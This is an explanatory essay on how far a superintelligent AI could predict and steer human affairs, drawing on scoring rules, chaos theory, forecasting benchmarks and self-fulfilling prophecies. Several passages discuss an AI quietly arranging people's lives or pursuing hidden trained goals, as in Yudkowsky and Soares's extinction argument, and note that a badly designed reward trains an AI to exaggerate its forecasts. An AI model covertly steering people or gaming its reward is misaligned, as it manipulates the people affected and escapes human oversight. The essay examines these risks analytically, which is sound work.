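# The power of a superintelligent AI to predict and steer human affairs

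## What prediction and steering mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Existing systems beat the best people at only some of these tasks, such as chess. Much of the discussion of what a superintelligence could do to people concerns prediction and steering. Prediction means forecasting what people will do, and steering means acting so that events turn out a particular way. A system good enough at both might arrange human affairs without using force, perhaps without anyone noticing.

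In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

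The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence its popular name, the singularity, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He described it as a point past which people's existing models of the world stop working, and expected it between 2005 and 2030. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, roughly a human mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that also thinks better. He doubted that a thousand years of high-speed dog thought would add up to one human insight. Neither kind would be all-knowing. By the standard given in Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, a superintelligence might be unable to count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, but no person or group of people should have a better estimate.

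Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, define intelligence by the work it does. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides that work into predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, explains this approach with a comparison to engines. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost no parts in common, but both count as engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Brains and computers may likewise share little inside and still do the same work. Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because a prediction can be checked against what happens, while no fact about the world settles where a system ought to steer.

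### How to grade a prediction

Prediction here means assigning probabilities to what will happen. Such predictions are harder to grade than they seem. If a developer trains an AI by rewarding it in proportion to the number it assigns to whatever turns out to be true, the AI will soon assign a huge number to everything. Requiring the numbers to add up to 100 percent prevents this, but the AI then maximizes its expected reward by putting all 100 percent on the outcome it considers most likely, even if it thinks that outcome has only a 60 percent chance.

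Suppose an AI's reward is the probability it gave to whatever outcome occurred, and an event has an 80 percent chance of happening. An AI that reports 100 percent gets a reward of 1 eight times in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.8. An AI that honestly reports 80 percent gets 0.8 eight times in ten and 0.2 the other two times, an average of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares omit the last term and give 0.64, but their conclusion still holds.) Because exaggerating gets a higher average reward, training on this reward produces an AI that exaggerates.

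The cure is to reward the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the reward becomes a penalty, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the truth approaches zero. For the same event, the averages come out like this:

| Reported chance | Average reward, plain probability | Average reward, natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
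| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

An honest report now earns the highest average reward, whether the true chance is 80 percent or some other figure. If the true chance is *p* and the report is *q*, the average logarithmic reward is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only where *q* equals *p*.

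Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. The logarithmic rule is proper, as are others, including one that uses squared errors. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the logarithm because it is the only proper rule that also gives the same total however the questions are divided. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, 75 percent to dry ground. The joint forecast of "blue and dry" is 60 percent, and ln 0.8 + ln 0.75 equals ln 0.6, so the forecaster can't gain by combining or splitting the questions. Developers train language models with essentially this rule, scoring the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next.

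Good predictors with the same information tend to agree, because they are predicting the same reality and are scored the same way. As they improve, their probabilities converge, even if they work differently inside. For example, any system that gets good at predicting the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect the sky to be blue, grey or dark.

This objectivity depends on somebody being able to check the answers. A single answer proves little, because events that a flawless forecaster gives a 20 percent chance will still happen about one time in five. The agreement holds only between systems that know the same things.

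### The free choice of destination

Steering means choosing actions so that events move towards an outcome the system aims at. An observer can judge how well a system steers only by knowing what that outcome is. If someone ends the evening with a pineapple pizza, an observer cannot tell whether the evening went well without knowing whether that person likes pineapple. Skill does not determine the goal, since opposing generals can be equally skilled and want opposite things. In mathematical terms, the goal is a free parameter, which means the rest of the problem leaves it open.

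For formal support, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem applies to any agent whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions. For instance, if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. Such an agent chooses as though it were maximizing the average value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The conditions do not restrict which outcomes get high numbers, so an agent that wants peace and one that wants paperclips can both meet them.

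Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any mind that works well does two separable jobs, one like believing and one like wanting. They use Aesop's fox to show the harm in mixing the two. The fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they were sour, so a failure of steering has distorted a prediction. If the fox later turns down an easy chance at the same grapes, it loses out because of that mistake.

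The theorem supports a little less than this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and in 1954 Leonard Savage derived beliefs and utilities together from an agent's choices. Both results describe the form that preferences take in an agent whose choices are consistent, but neither shows that a particular machine has preferences.

Prediction and steering pose different engineering problems. When a system predicts badly, more data and computing power will often fix the fault, because its predictions can be checked against what happens and corrected. But when a system steers towards the wrong place, more power gets it there faster. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." They grant that systems with different destinations can share much of the skill of steering, just as an instructor can teach driving without knowing where the pupil will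 want to go.

### Foreseeing the end without the steps

People might be able to foresee some things about a world with a superintelligence in it, although Vinge's singularity suggests they could foresee nothing. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the chess program Stockfish. They could not predict its moves against them, because anyone who could would have to play at least as well as Stockfish, but they could easily predict that it would win. A player's next move becomes harder to guess as the player gets stronger, while the result becomes easier to predict.

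Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains what such a bet involves. Believing that Garry Kasparov is a stronger chess player than another grandmaster means putting more probability on the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov has won, without knowing which of them will occur. According to the essay, this is possible because the onlooker knows what Kasparov is trying to do.

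The condition that we know the machine's aim is important and easy to overlook. We know Stockfish's aim because the rules of chess define a win. If a machine's aims emerged from training and nobody has managed to identify them, an onlooker could be sure that it would achieve them and still have no idea what they were.

### Influence, steering and control

An everyday example from the same essay helps separate three words that people often confuse. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't guess whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but is very confident that it will end up at the airport.

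Now add some detail. Rain slows the car. The visitor tells a long story, and the friend, listening, misses a turn. The rain and the story both change the journey without aiming at anything, and that is influence. The friend picks each turn for the sake of reaching the airport, and that is steering. (If the visitor had told the story in order to miss the flight, the story would have been steering too. The words could be exactly the same.)

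From here on, "control" means steering that still reaches its target when people or chance push the other way. If the friend has only memorized a list of turns, one closed street can keep the car from arriving, so the friend lacks control. A friend who knows the map has control, because they can drive around closures and still arrive even if the visitor keeps calling out wrong directions. Control comes in degrees and is always relative to some range of obstacles. Even the friend who knows the map would fail to arrive if a flood cut every road.

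A system can sometimes control an outcome without predicting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares's *The Road to Wanting* describes a thermostat that keeps a house between 70 and 74°F through all sorts of weather. But if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely, because it cannot detect that its plan has stopped working. A fixed response is enough when the target is narrow and the kind of disturbance is known. To handle obstacles that nobody listed in advance, a system needs some model of what its actions will lead to, so steering begins to depend on prediction.

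### Measuring how much a system steers

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring steering in bits. His method ranks the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them and assigns each one the probability it would have if nothing were steering. It then adds up the probabilities of all outcomes ranked at least as high as the one the system reached. The system's optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that total.

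Ten light switches have 1,024 possible settings. Someone who wants all ten on and succeeds has achieved a result that random flicking would produce once in 1,024 tries, which is 10 bits of steering. If either of two settings would have satisfied them, it is 9 bits. Each additional bit halves the chance of getting an acceptable result at random, so a one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome is about 40.

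Commenters on the essay raised awkward cases. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next toss. It can score barely one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds machinery around a star to make sure the coin is gone. The score depends on how small a target the system hit, not on how much resistance it could have overcome, so it is a better measure of steering than of control. It also ignores the resources the system used.

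Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains more optimization power than Einstein. In a third case, a brilliant AI sits on a disk with no way to affect the outside world, so it steers nothing. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" partly answers such cases, because a single lucky password would not count as intelligence. Even so, the cases show that how far a system can steer events, including what people do, depends on its access to the world as well as on how well it thinks.

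Yudkowsky also conceded that nobody can calculate the figure for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal to measure against. In human affairs, the baseline alone would make the figure impossible to calculate, because it requires probabilities for how history would have gone without the system.

### Whether the definition assumes its conclusion

Some critics object to including steering in the definition of intelligence at all. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares treat understanding and acting as one concept. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world, when that claim should require evidence. The review's counterexamples are an economist, who can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps, which can predict a commute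 but cannot clear the traffic.

In reply, the supplement's *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* uses "intelligence" as a label for certain capabilities, whatever process produces them. The book's third chapter argues separately that superintelligent machines would pursue ends. The notes to that chapter explain that "wanting" means only that a system reliably steers towards some outcome and adapts to obstacles; it need not feel anything. The argument for expecting this resembles the story of the two drivers. A system that has to succeed at many unfamiliar tasks does better with a map and a planner than with a list of turns, so training that rewards success will tend to produce planners.

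The reply seems right on the logic, since a definition cannot make a machine do anything. A system that forecast superbly but steered nothing would fall outside the definition of superintelligence, and the two abilities are illustrated separately, with the stock market for prediction and Stockfish for steering. But the review identifies a real risk in using one word for both abilities. When a system's forecasts improve, it is easy to call the system more intelligent and then assume that it is also getting better at steering.

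The computer scientist Lance Fortnow raises a better question in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but asks whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. Evidence can bear on that question because it concerns how machines behave.

Language models that run as agents now steer, at least within their tasks. Developers train the models themselves to carry out long tasks by rewarding success, and the models do much of the planning. The Reason review describes language models as "prediction without steering", with no ability to act in the world, and says that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan are conventional software written by hand. That description no longer fits. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could build a very strong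 predictor that did no steering, because good prediction takes experiments and planning.

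## How far human affairs can be predicted

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, later called Laplace's demon, that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces acting on it at one instant. If it could also do the necessary calculations, it would know the whole past and future with certainty. People who expect a superintelligence to foresee almost everything tend to have something like the demon in mind. On this view, if the world is completely regular, more intelligence should always bring more foresight.

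In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) dispute that last step. They accept that a superintelligence could far outdo people at many tasks, but argue that even unlimited intelligence would do some tasks badly, including forecasting certain kinds of system.

### The forecast horizon

A system is chaotic if small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of its present state grow exponentially. Laplace's demon avoids this problem because it knows the present state exactly. Real forecasters always start with some error because instruments have limited precision, computers round their results, and quantum physics limits how precisely the state of atoms can be known.

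Suppose the initial error is *δ* and it grows at a rate *λ*, so that after a time *t* it has become *δe*^(*λt*). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, *Δ*. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

*t* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the starting measurement. If errors double every day, *λ* is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely then extends the horizon by ln 1,000 ÷ 0.69, or about ten days. Each further thousandfold improvement adds another ten days, so a forecaster with instruments a billion times better than today's would see only about a month further.

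Weather may be even harder to predict than the simple formula implies. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) revisits an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Errors in the position of a large storm system double every three days or so, errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. A computer model might forecast storms seven days ahead. If its builders halve the size of the boxes into which it divides the atmosphere, and errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the sum 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … never gets past 14. No finite precision would therefore extend the forecast beyond two weeks, whereas the simple formula allows any horizon given enough precision. When Palmer wrote, mathematicians had not yet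 settled whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have this property.

Palmer also describes a test that Tobias Selz and George Craig ran on an AI weather model. They cut the initial errors to a thousandth of their usual size. The tiny errors then grew very quickly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument implies, but not in the AI model. It had learned from weather data in which the small-scale errors are already about as large as they can get, so its training data didn't show this rapid growth. A system that learns from records can therefore misestimate how far ahead it can predict.

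### What stays predictable

Chaos rules out only some forecasts. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson grant that in fairly simple chaotic systems the statistics remain predictable even after the exact path no longer is, though in more complicated ones the statistics can also change over time. Human affairs have many averages that are useful for forecasting, such as the number of people a large city's hospitals will admit in an ordinary week.

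Constraints and strong incentives also make human affairs easier to predict. Everyone who will turn 18 in 2040 was born in 2022, so planners already know roughly how many school leavers or possible recruits there can be. If a central bank announces that an old banknote will stop being valid in March, most people who hold one will spend it or exchange it by then. A forecaster can predict this while knowing almost nothing else about them, just as someone can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will win a game without knowing which moves it will play.

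A chaotic system can be easy to steer even though it is hard to predict, because small pushes have large effects. Limits on how well an AI can predict human affairs therefore don't necessarily limit its power to steer them.

### Whether people are chaotic

Nobody has settled whether human behaviour is itself chaotic. AI Impacts' review *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and orderly activity at nearly every scale. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically in lifelike conditions. When a light flashes more than 9 times a second, the retina's response repeats only every two flashes. Above 12 flashes a second it repeats every four, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. Evidence of chaos in the whole brain from scalp electrodes is disputed, because some kinds of noise produce the same signs. Chaos is clear in epileptic seizures, during which uncertainty about the state of the brain doubles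 in less than half a second.

Prediction depends on whether uncertainty about atoms carries through to a person's actions. If it averages out somewhere in between, a person could be predictable even though their neurons are not. AI Impacts considers it likely that the uncertainty carries all the way through in at least some part of the brain some of the time, and concludes that complete prediction of a brain is impossible. I.J. Good's machine could do without complete prediction, since it can be nearly certain that a person will go to work tomorrow even if no one can predict the electrical state of that person's brain one second from now.

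RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis by two neuroscientists, which suggests that chaos could help brains calculate probabilities. If that is right, an observer might be unable to predict any individual response but still learn the odds of each possible one.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a different argument, which doesn't rely on physics. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will later discover, because a person who could work out today the content of a discovery due in 2040 would have made the discovery today. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge. Popper held that no predictor, human or machine,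 can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

Popper's argument applies only partly to a superintelligence. A machine much better at science than people could foresee human discoveries by making them first. It could not foresee its own later discoveries this way, or those of an equally capable rival machine, and these would probably matter most in a world that contained such machines. The argument also concerns only the content of a discovery, so a forecaster may be confident that somebody will solve a problem within ten years without knowing how.

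Even that looser kind of forecast goes wrong in practice. A forecasting tournament on long-term risks to humanity included 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* compares the answers of subject experts with those of superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. The two groups did about equally well overall, and both beat educated members of the public. But both underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

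### Scoring forecasts of world events

These arguments show that human affairs can be predicted only up to a limit, but not how high that limit is. Finding out requires collecting forecasts and waiting to see whether they come true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this in the 1980s. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the specialists barely did better than random guessing. Tetlock later identified a small group of skilled amateurs and professionals, whom he called superforecasters.

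The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. This is the squared-error rule mentioned earlier, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

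ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, converts the average Brier score into an index from 0 to 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Harford gives the standings for autumn 2026, to which the table adds the matching Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
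| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always answering 50 percent | 50 | 0.25 |

The superforecasters' score of 68.9 is what a forecaster would earn by giving a probability of 68.9 percent to every event that then happened and 31.1 percent to every event that did not. It is not the percentage of questions they got right. Harford calls the score a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience. It is also better than it sounds, because someone who gave the likelier answer a probability of 89 percent every time, and was right 89 percent of the time, would score about the same, leaving aside ForecastBench's adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

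Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that for a single question, the index equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and scoring forecasters this way rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error, but the rankings are unaffected because the index always puts forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores.

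AI models quickly closed the gap with superforecasters. The benchmark's founding paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, found that the best language models of the day did worse than superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute adopted the index in March 2026, superforecasters led by 2.7 points, and a linear extrapolation of past progress gave May 2027 as the date of parity. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose scores differ from the superforecasters' by no more than chance could explain. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

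### Professionals against bots

A second comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Typical questions have included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date.

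In mid-2025, professional forecasters beat the bots on Metaculus by 20 points per question. Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so a lead of that size means, roughly, that the bots assigned about a fifth less probability to the actual outcomes than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the lead was 1.25 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that it then shrank to 0.26 points, with a *p*-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

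That does not prove the teams are equally good. On the 99 questions both teams answered in spring, the data were consistent with anything from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Individual professionals have also done better than individual bots, though their advantage is shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

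Bots have also started to win open contests. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot came third. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that a bot had won it, the first AI to win a seasonal cup. The cup is weaker evidence than the team matches, because luck can strongly affect the result over fifty questions, and when many bots enter, the luckiest of them has a good chance of winning.

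### An old baseline and borrowed prices

The ForecastBench result has drawn two serious objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the first. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but its facts are right. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, while AI systems keep answering new questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the Institute itself says grows less reliable. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news comes in.

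The design favours the humans in one respect, because their score is based on the median of 39 people's forecasts, and a median usually beats most of the individual forecasts. For this reason, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought it unfair to compare a single model with a crowd. The objection is weaker for a system like Cassi's, which pools several models.

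The other objection is that the models may be copying the crowd's forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters are shown the current price, which is a crowd's estimate of the probability. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compares 527 entries with those prices. It finds that 442 did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the price unchanged and that, after a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. On market questions, the Institute's own baseline models scored about 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50 percent every time, and 68.1 with it.

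Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, came close to beating the market price. Copying the price gave a score of 70.93 on market questions. The superforecasters' score was 4.67 points higher and Cassi's was 5.67 points higher. But the superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36 percent looked "about right". Dominus adds that a forecast's resemblance to a price doesn't show how a system produced it.

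So the ForecastBench scores partly measure skill at using the forecasts of a crowd that has already done much of the work. That still counts as prediction, and a superintelligence could do the same. But the scores give little idea of how well it would forecast where no market exists, which is the case for most of what people do. Both objections apply less to Metaculus, because its professionals answer current questions and the bots can't see their answers, although a bot that searches the web may find market prices on related events. The case for rough parity rests mainly on the Metaculus results.

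### Forecasting one person's life

An election result or an interest rate reflects the combined behaviour of many people. To arrange a particular person's life, a system would have to forecast what that person will do, and forecasts about individuals have a much poorer record.

The classic test is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020) by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000, and had gathered nearly 13,000 variables on them by the time the child was nine. The organisers gave 160 teams this data and some of the outcomes from age 15, and asked them to predict the rest. The six outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job.

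The organisers scored the entries by R², the share of the variation between families that a prediction accounts for. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that an expert had picked. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, as one would expect of good predictors with the same information.

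In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and interviewed them to find out why. They combined the interviews with a way of splitting a forecaster's error into two parts. Let *X* be everything the forecaster knows about a person, *Y* the outcome and *f*(*X*) the forecast. Then

average squared error = average of Var(*Y* | *X*) + average of (*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²

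The first term is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. The second is how much worse the forecast is than the best one possible with those data. A cleverer forecaster can shrink only the second.

Suppose 100 families have identical records and 20 of them will face eviction. With only those records, even a perfectly intelligent forecaster could do no better than to give each family a 20 percent risk, which yields an average Brier score of 0.16. Suppose someone then finds out which landlords plan to sell, and this divides the families into 50 with a 2 percent risk and 50 with a 38 percent risk. The new information improves the score to about 0.13 without any increase in the forecaster's intelligence.

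Richer records do help with some outcomes. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues trained a model similar in type to a language model on Danish health, work and income registers covering millions of people. It was better than actuarial tables and other machine-learning methods at predicting which people between 35 and 65 would die within four years. The causes of death in middle age often show up beforehand in medical and work records, which may be why death was easier to predict than school grades.

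### Simulating particular people

Researchers have also tried to get a language model to simulate how a particular person would answer questions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which then filled in a long social survey as each person would. The participants took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistent their own answers were. The simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations given only age, sex, race and political views managed about 71 percent, so those traits accounted for a good part of the match.

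In 2025, a tougher test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* by Peng, Toubia and colleagues, built simulations from people's answers to about 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the simulation's averaged only about 0.2. The detailed personal data helped the model rank people relative to one another but barely improved its guesses at each person's exact answer. The simulations' answers also varied less than the people's.

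The two results differ less than they seem to. Many survey questions have a common answer, so a simulation that gives it will often be right without capturing anything specific to the person. Giving everyone the same common answer does not raise a correlation across people.

Models are better at predicting patterns that people share. Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, in nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models. Predicting laboratory choices and survey answers is still a long way from predicting whom someone will marry or whether they will leave a job, and no simulation has been shown to predict those.

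### What more intelligence could add

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists quoted by Astral Codex Ten, think that trained human forecasters are already close to the limit of how well events such as elections can be predicted. They attribute most of the remaining error to chance in the events themselves, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of skilled people. As of December 2026, bots have matched skilled human forecasters but not clearly surpassed them. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, but it fits the opposite view equally well, because AI would have to match humans before surpassing them. Astral Codex Ten expects a decisive answer within two years.

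There is some evidence that forecasts can be more accurate than the crowd's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100 (lower is better). The sample is small, but it suggests that the market prices did not reflect everything people could work out.

The surest gain from machine intelligence is that it allows many more forecasts. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose system read election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a five-minute forecast that cited 212 sources. The forecast put the chance of halving the rate of colds and similar infections by 2040 at 7 percent; a rival system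 gave 8.8 percent and a human superforecaster 5 to 10. These estimates could agree and still be wrong, and nobody has a long record of scored forecasts on such questions. But forecasts that once took a paid team weeks are now cheap enough to make every day about any person or subject.

A superintelligence could extract more from existing records, identify which missing fact would be most useful, and find patterns that no one has looked for. Beyond that, it would need new data. Some of those data exist but are private, such as a landlord's plan to sell, so how well a system can forecast people depends partly on how closely it can watch them. Other data do not exist yet. For example, a file on a nine-year-old cannot include the teacher who will move to town when the child is twelve. To predict that move, a system would need data on the teacher and on whoever offers the teacher the job, and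 each further prediction would add its own errors. Publishing or acting on a forecast can also change what the people in it do.

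## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts about people can change what happens, because people may hear them and react, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. The sociologist Robert K. Merton drew this contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated the human case with an imaginary bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail, and depositors hurry to withdraw their money. The bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, and its failure looks like proof that the rumour was true.

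A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, is a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He was mainly concerned with racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Because the unions and many employers shut them out, thousands of Black workers took the jobs that employers offered during strikes. Black strikebreaking almost disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers.

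A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", though most writers now call it self-defeating or self-negating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the model look less accurate than it was. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient then dies, which makes the model look more accurate than it was.

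### How strong the effect is

A forecast that comes true may have been right anyway, or it may have come true because people believed it. To tell which, Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Researchers have tested this in schools by telling teachers that certain pupils, actually chosen at random, show unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, those pupils later scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on IQ tests than the rest, so about 63 percent of them beat the other group's median. Data from Michigan schools suggest a much larger effect on Black pupils, whose grades would rise from C to B+ if a teacher's expectations went from lowest to highest. But the Michigan teachers' expectations mostly matched the pupils' earlier results, so there were few false expectations that could have fulfilled themselves.

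The evidence on bank runs is weaker than Merton's story suggests. Runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily. However, the banks that failed in the 1930s, including during the Chicago panic of 1932, were already in worse condition than the banks that survived. Biggs finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances than the public did, and their confidence kept sound banks in business.

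An online music experiment that Biggs describes shows a similar limit. The researchers secretly reversed a popularity ranking, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded. Users' choices changed dramatically, but over time the very best songs climbed back up. False information about popularity can change what people choose, but quality still matters.

### How a published forecast can still be right

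The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions made economic forecasting impossible. A forecast published with enough authority would change what people did, and so make itself wrong. Correcting the forecast doesn't seem to help, because people would react to the corrected version too.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the argument simply in *Performative Prediction*. Let the forecast *p* and the outcome both be numbers between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome if the forecaster publishes *p*. The forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*.

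Now assume that *R* is continuous, which means that a slight change in the forecast never makes people's reaction jump. The gap *R*(*p*) − *p* can't be negative at *p* = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and it can't be positive at *p* = 1, because no outcome is above 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero for some *p*, and that forecast is correct.

For example, suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Each point that a published forecast gives her above 50 costs her a fifth of a point, because some supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 60 percent, she gets 58. If the pollster publishes 58.3 percent, she gets 58.3. (Votes come in whole numbers, so a real electorate's response isn't perfectly continuous, but with millions of voters the error is tiny.)

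The theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the pollster has to know how voters will react to the forecast, which may be harder than knowing how they would have voted without it.

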